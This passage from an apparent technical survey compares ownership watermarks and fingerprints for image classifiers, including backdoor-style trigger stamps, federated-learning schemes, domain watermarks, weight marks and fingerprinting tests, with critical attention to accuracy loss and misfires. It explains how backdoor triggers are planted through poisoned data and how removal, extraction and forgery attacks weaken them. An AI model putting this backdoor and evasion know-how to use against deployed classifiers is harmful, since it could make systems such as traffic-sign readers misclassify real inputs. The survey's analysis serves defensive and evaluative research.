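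To make the watermark durable, they perturb the weights during part of the training. At each step, the program looks for the small change to the weights that most increases the loss, and then trains the network to perform well in spite of it. The change $v_l$ in layer $l$ can be at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the size of that layer's weights $w_l$:

$$\|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\|.$$

$\gamma$ is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs, and 0.05 for CIFAR-100. A thief's fine-tuning also changes the weights slightly, so a watermark that tolerates the most damaging small change to the weights should survive fine-tuning better.

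The table gives clean accuracy before and after marking, and how often the stamp produced its target label on patches and on genuine test pictures.

| Dataset and stamp | Original accuracy | Marked accuracy | Response on patches | Response on genuine pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Trojan watermark | 94.00% | 91.02% | 95.66% | 97.68% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan square | 94.00% | 91.78% | 94.23% | 93.28% |
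| CIFAR-100, Trojan square | 72.34% | 69.78% | 87.61% | 70.24% |
| CIFAR-100, invisible pattern | 72.34% | 69.48% | 58.34% | 70.46% |
| GTSRB, smooth pattern | 93.66% | 91.46% | 94.42% | 13.29% |
| GTSRB, Trojan watermark | 93.66% | 90.89% | 75.13% | 74.35% |

Accuracy falls by 2.2 to 3.0 percentage points, considerably more than with generated anchors. These figures may also understate the typical loss, because Yu, Hong and colleagues selected stamps that reduced accuracy by less than three points. For a traffic-sign classifier, a 2.2-point loss means about 280 more errors on the 12,630 test pictures.

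Yu, Hong and colleagues ran two further tests on CIFAR-10 that help to explain the losses. When they embedded the two Trojan stamps using real training pictures, accuracy fell by only 0.22 and 0.07 points. When they used patches without weight perturbation, it fell by 1.36 and 1.62 points. The patches therefore seem to protect the decision boundary much less than real data does, and the perturbation adds to the loss.

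In exchange, the watermark is harder to remove. In a simulated theft, the thief reset the network's last layer and retrained the whole network on a tenth of the original data. The stamps embedded with real pictures then worked on only about 4% and 3% of triggers, while those embedded with patches and perturbation still worked on 58% and 24%. Retraining on genuine pictures may leave the network's response to street patches largely intact.

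The last column of the table matters most for misfires. The network never saw a stamped genuine picture during marking, yet in five of the six cases the stamp changed at least 70% of genuine pictures to the target label. If the triggers share a stamp, the watermark can affect genuine pictures even when the triggers come from outside the task. A sticker that resembles the stamp could make the network misclassify a real traffic sign. The smooth pattern on GTSRB is the exception, with a response of 94% on patches and 13% on signs. The training doesn't enforce this difference, so an owner would have to test for it.

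### When the server has no data

In federated learning, many devices train one network without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current weights to some of the devices, called clients. Each client trains the network on its own pictures and returns the new weights, which the server averages. Every client therefore receives a full copy of the network that it could steal, and the server has no pictures it could use to protect a watermark.

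*WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first watermark for this setting. If the server embeds the watermark only before training, it fades, and by the last round networks marked this way matched just 15% of the triggers on CIFAR-10. If the server waits until training is over, a client can keep the unmarked network from the previous round. In WAFFLE, the server therefore trains the network on the triggers before the first round and again after every round, until the network matches 98% of them or has gone through them 100 times.

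Training on triggers alone ruined accuracy for Li and Wang but does little damage in WAFFLE, probably because the network still classifies most of the triggers as intended after the previous round and needs only small corrections. Tekgul and colleagues also chose a low learning rate so that these corrections would not disturb the main task. In every round but the last, the clients then train on genuine pictures again, which can repair some of the damage.

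The triggers are noise pictures with a coloured shape added. Each class has ten triggers, with its own shape, colour and position. Across four training schedules, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.17 percentage points on MNIST and 0.63 on CIFAR-10, where unmarked networks reached about 86%. In a harder test, where each client had pictures from only two classes, the largest drops were 0.83 points on MNIST and 0.73 on CIFAR-10.

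Pure noise triggers lower accuracy on MNIST by between 0.78 and 1.38 points, far more than patterned ones do. The network has to memorise each pure noise picture separately, whereas it can learn a simple rule for triggers that share a shape. It could also apply that rule to genuine pictures with a similar shape in the same place, so patterned triggers may raise the risk of misfires even though they reduce average accuracy less. Pasting the shapes onto ordinary photographs would measure that risk.

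WAFFLE's method of generating triggers has become the baseline for many later server-side schemes, according to *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025). The paper also describes a hybrid scheme that tries to keep the network accurate on both genuine images and triggers through continual learning, a family of methods for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. *FLClear* (2025) contrasts trigger-based schemes with those in which the server writes ownership information directly into the weights.

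Other designs are meant to limit where the watermark acts. In *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025), the server gives each client a copy of the model with its own triggers, so that a leaked copy identifies the client. It trains these triggers only in a reserved part of the weights. The paper reports that this part remains highly coupled with the rest of the network. The coupling makes the watermark hard to remove, but reserving weights therefore doesn't fully isolate genuine inputs from the triggers.

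*Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (2024) deals with misfires more directly. Clients embed their own watermarks, and two clients may choose similar triggers with different labels. The server reconstructs the triggers from the networks that clients submit and makes them ineffective on normal images, so a genuine picture that happens to contain a trigger pattern should keep its ordinary label.

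In split learning, the server has even less access because each client keeps some of the network's layers to itself. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (2025) shows that the server can still watermark those layers through the training signals it sends back, without seeing the client's images, labels or weights.

### Classes that surrogate data misses

Generated triggers avoid most of the practical problems of using real images. A hospital can prove in court that it owns a classifier without showing patients' photographs, and an owner can recompute the triggers from a key instead of keeping a collection of images secure. Surrogate data lets a buyer or a server embed a watermark without the training set. However, surrogate data may retain some details of private images, because its generator learns from a network trained on them.

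A generated trigger can still have an incorrect label. Pure noise has no correct label, so the label a classifier gives it harms nobody, but a stamp learned on synthetic images can still change the labels of genuine images that carry it. An owner can avoid a mismatch by generating images that fit their labels, for example with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

Surrogate data protects the decision boundary only where it has examples, and it may have few or none for rare classes. In an extreme case, Choi and colleagues gave a CIFAR-100 network pictures of pure noise, and it put 94% of them in one class and none in 49 of the 100 classes. A trained generator should do much better, since it searches for areas that the student hasn't copied. But if it produces a certain class only once in 1,000 pictures on average, a set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example of that class.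 Matching the scores for every class, as Li and Wang do, helps a little, because a picture of a cat then also constrains the score for "lynx", though only for inputs similar to that cat.

Li and Wang, Yan and colleagues, and Yu, Hong and colleagues all judge their methods by average accuracy, which would barely fall if the classifier got worse at recognizing a rare class.

A buyer who has no genuine pictures can't measure average accuracy or count misfires. But the buyer still has the original network, and can compare its labels with the marked network's without knowing the correct ones. The buyer could run both networks on the first few thousand pictures that customers send, with the customers' permission, and have a person check only the pictures that the two networks label differently.

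## Watermarks whose triggers have correct or harmless answers

An owner can also recognise a copied classifier by its correct answers. Suppose an owner trains a network to give the true labels of a hundred difficult pictures that nearly every other network mislabels. If a rival's classifier also labels almost all of them correctly, it probably derives from the owner's, even though neither network has learned any wrong labels. A genuine input that resembles one of these triggers will tend to get its correct label, so the watermark does no damage if it also affects inputs other than the triggers.

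Frontier stitching already used correct labels for slightly altered photographs, but unmarked networks sometimes classified these correctly too. *Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that makes a network classify hard pictures correctly, rather than misclassify easy ones as conventional watermarks do.

### Harmful degree

Guo and colleagues measure the harm a watermark does on its own triggers. Take $N$ triggers $t_i$ with true labels $y_i$, a watermarked classifier $\hat{M}$ and an unmarked classifier $M$. The harmful degree is the share of triggers that the watermarked classifier gets wrong:

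$$H = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{M}(t_i)\neq y_i\}}{N}.$$

The relatively harmful degree subtracts the share that the unmarked classifier gets wrong:

$$\hat{H} = H - \frac{\#\{i : M(t_i)\neq y_i\}}{N}.$$

The published formula has the watermarked classifier in both terms, which would always give zero, but the reported results fit the version above.

For a conventional stamp on CIFAR-10, the marked network misclassified every stamped picture and an unmarked one misclassified 9% of them, so $H$ was 1.00 and $\hat{H}$ was 0.91. The domain watermark cut the error rate on its triggers from 87% to 10%, so $H$ was 0.10 and $\hat{H}$ was −0.77.

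Both measures need a true label for every trigger, so they don't apply to abstract pictures or noise. They also leave out all genuine inputs that aren't triggers. A watermark with a strongly negative $\hat{H}$ can still change the labels of ordinary photographs, so the owner also needs to measure clean accuracy and the disagreement rate.

### A visual style that ordinary networks misread

*Domain Watermark* protects datasets rather than models. Suppose a university publishes a collection of pictures for research only and suspects that a company has trained a commercial classifier on it. The university had no control over the training and could only alter some pictures before publication. It can now test its suspicion by querying the company's classifier, but only if the classifier returns probabilities.

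Guo and colleagues begin by searching for a visual style that ordinary networks can't read. A small generator passes each photograph through four filters of different sizes, shifts the results and mixes them into a strange-looking version of the same picture. If $z$ and $\hat{z}$ are a classifier's internal representations of the original and the stylised picture, the generator minimises

$$I(z;\hat{z}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_c(z,\hat{z}).$$

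The first term is the information that the two representations share. The second penalises differences between the average representations of each class, so a stylised frog still has something in common with other frogs. Meanwhile, the classifier trains to label both versions correctly and to increase the shared information. The generator therefore has to find a style that stays difficult for the classifier even as the classifier trains on it.

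The university could simply add stylised pictures to the dataset, but users would notice and delete them. Guo and colleagues instead make faint changes $\delta$ to 10% of the ordinary pictures, altering each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255 and keeping the true labels. They choose the changes to maximise

$$\cos\big(\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_t,\ \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_i(\delta)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on the altered pictures and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is mainly the loss on the stylised ones. When this cosine is close to 1, a training step on the altered pictures moves the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on the stylised ones. The network learns to read the style without seeing it.

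$\mathcal{L}_t$ also contains a term that discourages the network from learning other strange styles, because the secret style must remain distinctive. This term has no further effect once the network performs as poorly on the other styles as an unmarked network does.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for unmarked and marked networks. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

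| Pictures | Network | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unmarked | 91.89 | 85.61 | 60.13 |
| Ordinary | Marked | 90.86 | 84.58 | 59.10 |
| Secret style | Unmarked | 13.10 | 9.50 | 6.00 |
| Secret style | Marked | 90.45 | 82.00 | 58.08 |
| Other styles | Unmarked | 15.10 | 16.00 | 12.60 |
| Other styles | Marked | 10.30 | 11.60 | 15.40 |

The marked networks classify images in the secret style almost as accurately as ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by exactly 1.03 percentage points on all three datasets, which is an unlikely coincidence and may be a reporting error. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with three different styles, the losses were 0.36, 0.51 and 0.61 points. Even this watermark therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly on ordinary inputs.

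On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the marked networks were also more than four points worse at classifying images in other styles. The separate test gave mixed results, with two networks slightly better than unmarked ones and one worse. None of these styles looks like fog or night photography, so the results give little evidence about real changes in conditions. Still, an owner who trains a network to generalise less should check its accuracy on genuine photographs taken in unfamiliar conditions.

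The choice of test pictures could also affect the claim of harmlessness. According to the paper's appendix, the altered pictures come from a single class, and the ownership test appears to use only pictures of that class. A network could pass such a test by assigning that class to everything in the secret style, and the style would then cause misclassification just as a stamp does. The training objective penalises this, because it scores stylised pictures of every class against their true labels. Reporting the harmful degree separately for each class would show whether it happens.

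The two measures of harm also apply to model watermarks, since they require only two networks and some labelled pictures. The method applies only in part. A model's owner controls the training and could use the stylised pictures openly, without hiding their effect in faint changes. But someone who copies a model through queries never sees the altered pictures that a dataset thief would train on. Guo and colleagues tested fine-tuning and pruning but not model extraction, so it is unclear whether a copy would inherit the ability to recognise the stylised pictures.

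### Difficult pictures from a diffusion model

Zhu and colleagues apply the same principle to models and design their watermark to survive extraction. They want trigger pictures that have an obvious correct label, are hard for other networks to classify, look like ordinary data and keep working when a thief tries to disable them. They generate these pictures with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture of the requested class appears.

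Zhu and colleagues steer this process towards pictures that an ordinary classifier misclassifies. They first change the starting noise, which affects the picture's composition and shapes. Calculating how every noise value influences the finished picture would take too much computing, so they treat that influence as constant and use only the classifier's response to the picture.

They then nudge the picture at each denoising step. If $x_\tau$ is the unfinished picture, $c$ the requested class and $f$ the classifier, the update is

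$$x_\tau \leftarrow x_\tau + \xi\,\nabla_{x_\tau}\mathcal{L}(f(x_\tau), c),$$

where $\xi$ sets the size of the nudge. This raises the classifier's loss on the correct class, while the diffusion model keeps pulling the picture back towards something that looks like class $c$. Finally, they adjust the fine detail of the finished picture, with a denoising step after each adjustment to keep it natural. They select the triggers for quality and for how well they fool other networks.

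If the requested class is "parachute", the result might be an image of a parachute with an unusual shape and lighting, which a person recognises but most networks misclassify. The owner adds this image to the training data with the label "parachute".

The label is safe only if the picture really shows a parachute. The steering favours pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong, and some of these may be ambiguous to people too. If a trigger looks more like a golf ball, the network would learn an ordinary labelling error from it. The owner can guard against this by asking several people to label the triggers without telling them the requested class.

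### Making the network easier to copy

A thief's queries normally don't include the triggers, so the copy has to learn to recognise them indirectly, from other inputs. Zhu and colleagues train the owner's network to be a "friendly teacher", whose behaviour a copy can imitate closely. During training, they blank out random patches of pictures and penalise the network if its output changes. They also look for weights that keep the watermark working after small alterations. These measures apply to the whole training set, not only the triggers.

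The owner also softens the probabilities the service returns by dividing the network's scores by a number called the temperature. With scores of 6, 2 and 0 for three classes, the usual probabilities are 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 2, they become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The predicted label stays the same, but the thief learns more about how the network ranks the other classes.

This change also affects honest customers who rely on the probabilities. Softening can improve calibration if the network was overconfident, and harm it if the temperature is too high. The friendly-teacher approach may also help the thief make a better product. On CIFAR-10, the copy was 94.59% accurate, compared with 94.04% for the owner's model.

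### Control pictures and the results

For the ownership test, Zhu and colleagues generate control pictures the same way as the triggers. They keep only those that the marked network still gets wrong, and use an equal number of controls and triggers. The suspect network's score is its accuracy on the triggers minus its accuracy on the controls. A rival network that is simply good at difficult pictures should do well on both sets and score near zero, while a copy should do well mainly on the triggers.

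| Dataset | Clean accuracy, marked | Score of an unmarked network | Score of an extracted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.04% | −1% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.60% | 0.2% | 83% |
| Imagenette | 98.00% | 0% | 68% |

On Imagenette, unmarked networks were 98.32% accurate, and the watermarked network was 0.32 points less accurate. This difference could be chance, because it is smaller than the standard deviation among the unmarked networks (0.54 points). Zhu and colleagues don't give unmarked accuracy for the CIFAR datasets, but their network was more accurate on both than networks with the four conventional watermarks they tested. Their watermarked network was also about as resistant as an unmarked one to attacks that reuse a single pattern, and more resistant to attacks that alter each picture separately.

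The copies' high scores probably depend on the probabilities returned with the labels. Zhu and colleagues' network classified all its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly, and the thief used those same pictures as queries. The returned labels were therefore the same as the ordinary training labels, and nobody could learn a watermark from those alone, so the 88% score must come from the probabilities. An owner whose service returns only labels shouldn't expect the same result for such queries.

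With other queries, the labels may also provide some of the evidence. When the thief copied the CIFAR-10 network using CIFAR-100 pictures, the score rose to 97%, and in the reverse experiment it was about 95%. Copies of a larger network, EfficientNetV2, scored 80% to 81% on CIFAR-10.

### Scattering the wrong answers

An owner who keeps wrong labels can try to make the errors less useful to an attacker. If every stamped picture gets the label "20 km/h", an attacker who discovers the stamp can make a car slow down at any sign with that stamp. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) makes the wrong answers unpredictable instead. Like Guo and colleagues, Li, Bai and colleagues designed their watermark for datasets.

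In the simpler version, the dataset's owner stamps 10% of the pictures and gives each one a random label. A network trained on them learns that the stamp makes the usual label unreliable, but it has no fixed replacement to learn. Li and colleagues measure how widely the predictions scatter with a quantity they call prediction dispersibility:

$$D_p = -\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{N_j}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}P_i^{(j)}\log P_i^{(j)}.$$

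Here $N_j$ of the $N$ stamped test pictures show class $j$, and $P_i^{(j)}$ is the share of those pictures that the network labels $i$. If the network labels every stamped frog "airplane", frogs contribute nothing to the total. With ten classes, $D_p$ reaches its maximum of 2.30 (using natural logarithms) when the network spreads each class evenly over all ten labels. On CIFAR-10, $D_p$ was 0.00 for the conventional stamp and 2.25 for the random labels.

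A stealthier version leaves all the labels correct. It makes small changes to 10% of the training pictures. The changes differ from picture to picture and are chosen so that a network trained on the dataset gives wrong and uncertain answers on new pictures with similar changes. Its CIFAR-10 score was only 1.26, about what predictions spread evenly over three or four classes would give, so an attacker could often narrow down the wrong answer but couldn't choose it.

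Both versions lowered clean accuracy more than the conventional stamp did. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, with the change from the unmarked network in brackets.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | 50 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.53 | 67.30 |
| Stamp with one label | 91.52 (−1.01) | 65.64 (−1.66) |
| Stamp with random labels | 90.59 (−1.94) | 62.60 (−4.70) |
| Small changes, correct labels | 86.99 (−5.54) | 59.64 (−7.66) |

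The last row shows that correct training labels don't make a watermark harmless. The network still learned to misclassify the triggers, and it had the largest losses on ordinary pictures.

Li and colleagues call their watermarks harmless because nobody can choose which wrong answer the network gives. On CIFAR-10, the networks still misclassified about 92% of triggers with the first version and 90% with the second. Guo and colleagues tested both versions and found relatively harmful degrees of 0.76 and 0.80, not far below the 0.91 of a conventional stamp.

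Whether scattering helps depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs the classifier to label a stop sign as one particular other sign loses most of that control. But someone trying to get a banned picture past a content filter only needs to avoid the label "banned", so almost any scattered answer will do. Scattering also doesn't make accidental misfires less likely, although the resulting wrong labels won't all be the same.

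To test ownership, Li and colleagues measure how much the trigger pattern lowers the probability that a suspect's network assigns to the correct label. They use only pictures that the network classifies correctly without the trigger, and claim that it was trained on the protected dataset if the average drop is significantly greater than 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the average drop with the random-label version was 0.76 for networks trained on the protected dataset and 0.002 for an independent network.

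### One label for several outside classes

Xiao and colleagues use triggers for which none of the classifier's labels is correct. For a CIFAR-10 network, they take 150 pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10's and give them all the same label. They call this a class-feature watermark because the network treats the varied pictures as members of one invented class.

Despite that description, the network doesn't seem to get an extra output. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the shared label is 0, which usually means "airplane" in that dataset. If the outside classes included mushrooms and lamps, the network would learn to label both "airplane". A lamp has no correct label in such a classifier, so this harms nobody as long as users send only pictures of the ten real classes.

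The invented class makes the watermark harder to remove. Xiao and colleagues' own removal attack works on the boundary between an ordinary picture and its stamped or altered version, and these triggers have no such pairs. After embedding the triggers, they fine-tune the network with the alignment loss described earlier, which helps the watermark to survive copying. They also keep the triggers close together in the ways that matter for copying:

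$$\mathcal{L}_{CD^2} = \frac{1}{N_w^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|\big(r(x_i)-r(x_j)\big)V\big|.$$

Here $r(x_i)$ is the network's last internal representation of trigger $x_i$, $N_w$ is the number of triggers, and $V$ contains the main directions in which the representations of genuine pictures vary. Copying distorts the triggers' representations mostly along these directions. If two triggers differ little along them, the distortion moves both representations by a similar amount, so they stay close together.

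A removal attack may therefore move the whole group of triggers from "airplane" to another label instead of scattering it. In one experiment, many triggers moved to label 3. The ownership test accepts either the original label or this second one. By this test, CIFAR-10 copies made with two extraction methods kept 94% and 88% of the triggers before the removal attack, and 79% and 75% after it. An unmarked network scored 12%.

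Counting two labels makes false accusations easier. If the accuser could choose the second label after seeing the suspect's answers, an unmarked network that put half the triggers in one class would score at least 50%. Xiao and colleagues find that the second label is predictable from the first, so the owner can commit to both in advance, and a judge should require the owner to do so.

Average accuracy on genuine inputs usually falls only slightly. It fell by 0.29 percentage points on CIFAR-10, by 0.35 points on CIFAR-20, which sorts the CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broader classes, and by 0.14 and 0.34 points in text and speech classifiers, respectively. The drop on ImageNette was larger, at 2.70 points.

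Xiao and colleagues don't report accuracy for separate classes or for genuine inputs close to the triggers, where errors are most likely. If one of the outside classes were wolves, for example, the network would learn to label wolves "airplane" and might give a genuine photograph of a grey dog the same label. The drop in accuracy on ImageNette amounts to about 106 of the 3,925 test pictures. If the network gave all of those pictures the watermark's label, the share of its predictions of that label that are correct would fall from about 88% to 69%. The real effect could be much smaller, and the existing predictions would be enough to measure it.

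One safeguard against false ownership matches may make such misfires more likely. Triggers that are too unlike the genuine data can produce many false matches, perhaps because unmarked networks tend to put very unfamiliar pictures in one class. Xiao and colleagues therefore claim ownership only if the trigger set scores above 0.98 on a similarity scale where 1 means that its distribution matches the genuine data. This rule protects innocent developers by keeping the triggers close to genuine inputs, but that closeness also makes a genuine input more likely to resemble a trigger. The owner could keep the similarity requirement and still reject outside classes that resemble a real one, as wolves resemble dogs.

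### When independent models are right too

The advantage of random wrong labels over correct ones is that a rival's network matches a random label from $C$ classes with probability $1/C$, however good the network is. A better network is more likely to match correct labels, so the judge has to estimate how many triggers an independent network would get right. That estimate can go out of date as networks improve.

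Suppose the owner has 100 triggers and wants a network that wasn't copied from theirs to pass less than 1% of the time. If such networks get each trigger right with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the threshold must be at least 31 correct answers. It rises to 63 at a probability of 0.5 and to 90 at 0.8. If a copy still gets 88 right, that score is overwhelming evidence of copying when the probability is 0.2, but it misses the threshold when the probability is 0.8.

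The judge also has to check that the triggers are hard for neural networks, because a dishonest accuser could present fairly easy pictures and call the suspect model's correct answers proof of theft. A person can see that "automobile" is the wrong label for a dog, but can't tell by looking whether a picture is hard for a network. The judge would have to run independent networks on the triggers, ideally ones as capable as the suspect model.

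Guo and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a strong independent network correctly classifying pictures in their secret style. They consider this very unlikely because the number of possible styles is enormous, only the owner knows which one was used, and the pictures look too unnatural for anyone to collect by accident. They add that no existing network generalised as well as a person, and that their test requires good results on many pictures, which a few lucky answers wouldn't satisfy.

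Their experiments support this for the networks they tried. They trained an unmarked CIFAR-10 network with strong data augmentation, including random rotations and colour changes. Its accuracy on the secret style was 30.15%, compared with 13.10% for the ordinary unmarked network, but it didn't pass the test. To pass, a network's average probability for the correct label must fall by significantly less than 0.25 when the style is applied. A network that averages 0.95 on ordinary pictures would have to average above 0.70 on stylised ones. Training with a method designed to help networks cope with new styles didn't produce a false match either.

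The argument from secrecy is stronger than the argument from current ability. Even if nobody guessed the style, a future network could classify pictures in that style correctly because it was good at strange-looking pictures in general. Guo and colleagues tested networks trained on the small datasets themselves. A harder test would use classifiers built on large vision models trained on hundreds of millions of varied pictures.

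Their last reply is to propose an official body where companies register every commercial model and its training data before release. If a network failed the ownership test, the body could inspect the registered data for the protected pictures, and a mistaken accuser would pay compensation. A false match would then start an investigation rather than decide the case. But the proposal depends on a registry that can verify what companies submit, and if regulators had one, the watermark would be useful mainly for deciding whom to inspect.

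Zhu and colleagues' control pictures address the objection more directly, since a network that gets 95% of both sets right scores zero. The owner of a style watermark could similarly compare accuracy on the secret style with accuracy on other strange styles. Guo and colleagues' marked CIFAR-10 network was about 90% accurate on the secret style and 10% on the others, a gap that general ability wouldn't explain.

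Controls work only if they are as hard as the triggers for independent networks. Zhu and colleagues choose controls that the marked network still gets wrong, which may favour pictures that are unusually hard or unclear. The unmarked networks in their tests showed no such bias, with scores of −1% to 0.2%, but a much stronger network might. If an innocent developer's network got 90% of the triggers right but only 60% of the controls, it would score 30%. The owner can reduce this risk by randomly setting aside some generated pictures before training and using them as controls, however the marked network classifies them.

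Better networks can also help a thief. If the thief trains a copy on other difficult pictures until it gets 95% of the triggers and 90% of the controls right, its score falls to 5% and the owner can't use it to prove theft, even though the copy has kept the watermark. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on adversarial examples reduced the score to about 56%. The owner can generate harder triggers as classifiers improve, but can teach them only to new versions of the network, not to copies already stolen.

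## Ownership evidence that does not depend on wrong labels for triggers

Triggers with correct labels still change a network's answers, because the owner has to train it to correctly classify pictures that other networks get wrong. Owners can also look for evidence in the mistakes a network already makes, in its weights, or in the probabilities it outputs. Some of these methods require no changes to the deployed model, while in one the owner's service deliberately gives paying customers wrong answers.

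### Comparing mistakes without changing the model

Fingerprinting identifies a model by traits it already has. (Lederer and colleagues instead use the word for marks that show which recipient leaked a copy.) Two networks with the same accuracy usually make different mistakes, and a lightly altered copy keeps most of the original's mistakes. Many fingerprints use adversarial examples, inputs the owner computes to lie near the decision boundary. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, showed that ordinary photographs are enough to identify a model.

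Researchers made 1,046 variants of 35 off-the-shelf ImageNet classifiers, for example by pruning, fine-tuning or compressing the input pictures. If the suspect model is on the owner's list of known models, a program identifies it by elimination. The program picks a photograph on which the candidates disagree, sends it to the suspect model and crosses off every candidate that would have given a different label. Successful tests took at most three queries, and usually one. The program failed only when two variants of the same classifier gave identical labels for every photograph.

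A thief is more likely to use a variant that the owner has never seen. In that case, Maho and colleagues send a random selection of photographs and record only whether each answer is right. Let $Y$ be 1 when the owner's network is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let $Z$ be the same for the suspect. The distance between the two networks is

$$D = 1 - \frac{I(Y;Z)}{\min\big(H(Y),H(Z)\big)},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable one network's results are. Identical results give a distance of 0, and unrelated results give 1. Suppose the owner's network is right on 30 of 100 photographs. A suspect that is right on 27 of those 30 and on 7 of the other 70 has a distance of 0.48. If it is right on 24 of the 30 and 35 of the other 70, the distance is 0.93, and the small remaining similarity may only mean that some photographs are easier than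 others.

Easy photographs provide little evidence of ownership because nearly every network classifies them correctly. With 100 photographs chosen at random, the test detected 79.4% of the variants. When the owner's network had misclassified 70% of the photographs, the test detected 91.1%. The table shows how detection with this 30/70 mix improves with more queries.

| Queries | 20 | 50 | 100 | 160 | 500 |
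|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants detected | 55.0% | 83.4% | 91.1% | 95% | 98.7% |

For comparison, IP-Guard, a fingerprint that uses adversarial examples, detected 66.9% with 100 queries.

Maho and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of tests on unrelated models produce a false ownership match. An owner who tested 20 innocent rivals would therefore accuse one on average. With random trigger labels, the owner can make the binomial test as strict as a court requires by adding triggers. The owner can't do this calculation for a fingerprint. Maho and colleagues "strongly disagree" with researchers who think fingerprints can replace watermarks.

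The test also needs a classifier that makes mistakes. A network with 99.9% accuracy gets only ten of 10,000 pictures wrong, which leaves little to compare. Maho and colleagues assume that the thief can't do much retraining, so these detection rates don't apply to model extraction. An extracted copy is trained on the original's answers, including its mistakes, so it may keep part of the fingerprint, but it could differ from the original far more than a pruned variant does.

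Dataset inference, another test that leaves the model unchanged, can falsely accuse a rival who has similar data. The test, by Maini and colleagues, measures how far pictures lie from a suspect model's decision boundary to check whether the model has learned from the owner's private training pictures. In *MOVE*, Li and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training pictures into two non-overlapping halves and trained a network on each. The test wrongly flagged each network as a copy of the other, with p-values of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the suspect behaves as the test assumes an innocent model would. That assumption failed here because networks trained on similar pictures can learn similar features without any theft.

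### Marks in the weights

An owner can embed a watermark in a model's weights while keeping every training label correct. This approach uses no trigger images, so a genuine input cannot set off the watermark by resembling one. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2026) presents NeuralMark, a recent method of this kind.

The owner generates a random table of numbers, $K$, as the secret key and hashes it into a message $b$ of 256 bits. The program lines up the weights of one layer, repeats the message alongside them and keeps only the weights next to a 1. It does this four times, which leaves about one weight in 16. It then averages these in groups to get a shorter list, $\tilde{w}$, and computes

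$$\tilde{b} = \sigma(\tilde{w}K),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for differences between $\tilde{b}$ and $b$. To check a suspect, a verifier repeats the calculation on its weights, rounds each result to 0 or 1 and counts the matching bits.

NeuralMark's hash makes its watermark hard to forge. With the original weight-marking method of Uchida and colleagues, a forger can invent a message and then calculate a key that appears to extract it from somebody else's network. Yao and colleagues did this and got a 100% match. In NeuralMark, the key determines the message and the message determines which weights are used, so changing the key to improve the match also changes the message and the selection of weights. Forged messages matched about half the bits, as expected by chance. Yao and colleagues require at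 least 88.29% of the bits to match, or 227 out of 256, which a forged key would achieve with a probability below $2^{-128}$.

The mark also survived strong removal attacks. When an attacker embedded a second mark with 1,000 times the usual strength, all 256 bits of the owner's mark remained readable, compared with only 54% of the bits with Uchida and colleagues' method. Retraining with a much higher learning rate erased NeuralMark but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.65% to 75.2%.

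On five image datasets, the mark changed the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by between −0.38 and +0.11 percentage points. With nine other networks on CIFAR-100, the changes ranged from −1.26 to +0.69 points. Yao and colleagues don't report the disagreement rate.

The owner can't test for this kind of watermark remotely, because a verifier has to read the suspect model's weights. The watermark also doesn't protect against model extraction, because a copy trained on the original model's outputs develops its own weights. Li and colleagues propose obtaining the weights in two stages. The owner first gathers evidence through queries, and then an official registry, like the one Guo and colleagues suggest, demands the model file. Yao and colleagues likewise assume a fully trusted verifier.

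Weight marks may also suit *foundation models*, which are large networks that buyers are expected to fine-tune for their own tasks. *ActiveMark* (2025) marks foundation models for vision and can recognise copies fine-tuned for classification or segmentation. It also derives upper bounds on the probabilities of a false match and of missing a copy, which FBI can't offer.

### Repainted pictures with their true labels

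MOVE marks a network by changing how it processes pictures. Li and colleagues repaint a few training pictures in a chosen visual style but keep the true labels, so the owner's network learns something about the style that other networks don't, without learning any wrong labels. They also train an unmarked network on the original pictures, then train a meta-classifier to tell the two networks apart. They apply a statistical test to the meta-classifier's outputs to decide whether a suspect network carries the mark.

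The domain watermark is similar to MOVE, but it tests whether the suspect model can still recognise the stylised pictures. MOVE's meta-classifier can detect subtler differences, so the marked network doesn't have to classify pictures correctly that other networks get wrong. However, a judge has to trust a trained classifier, whose error rate is harder to calculate than the chance of matching random labels.

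One version of MOVE needs the suspect model's file, and another needs only the model's predicted probabilities. Li and colleagues did not cover services that return only labels, arguing that a harmless watermark can't be detected there because it causes no abnormal predictions. But Zhu and colleagues' difficult pictures show that correct labels can also serve as evidence.

### A message in the explanation

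A watermark can be stored in a network's feature attributions, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributes to a prediction, without changing the prediction. In *Explanation as a Watermark*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) train a network so that its attributions for a secret trigger picture encode a message, while the network still gives the picture its correct label.

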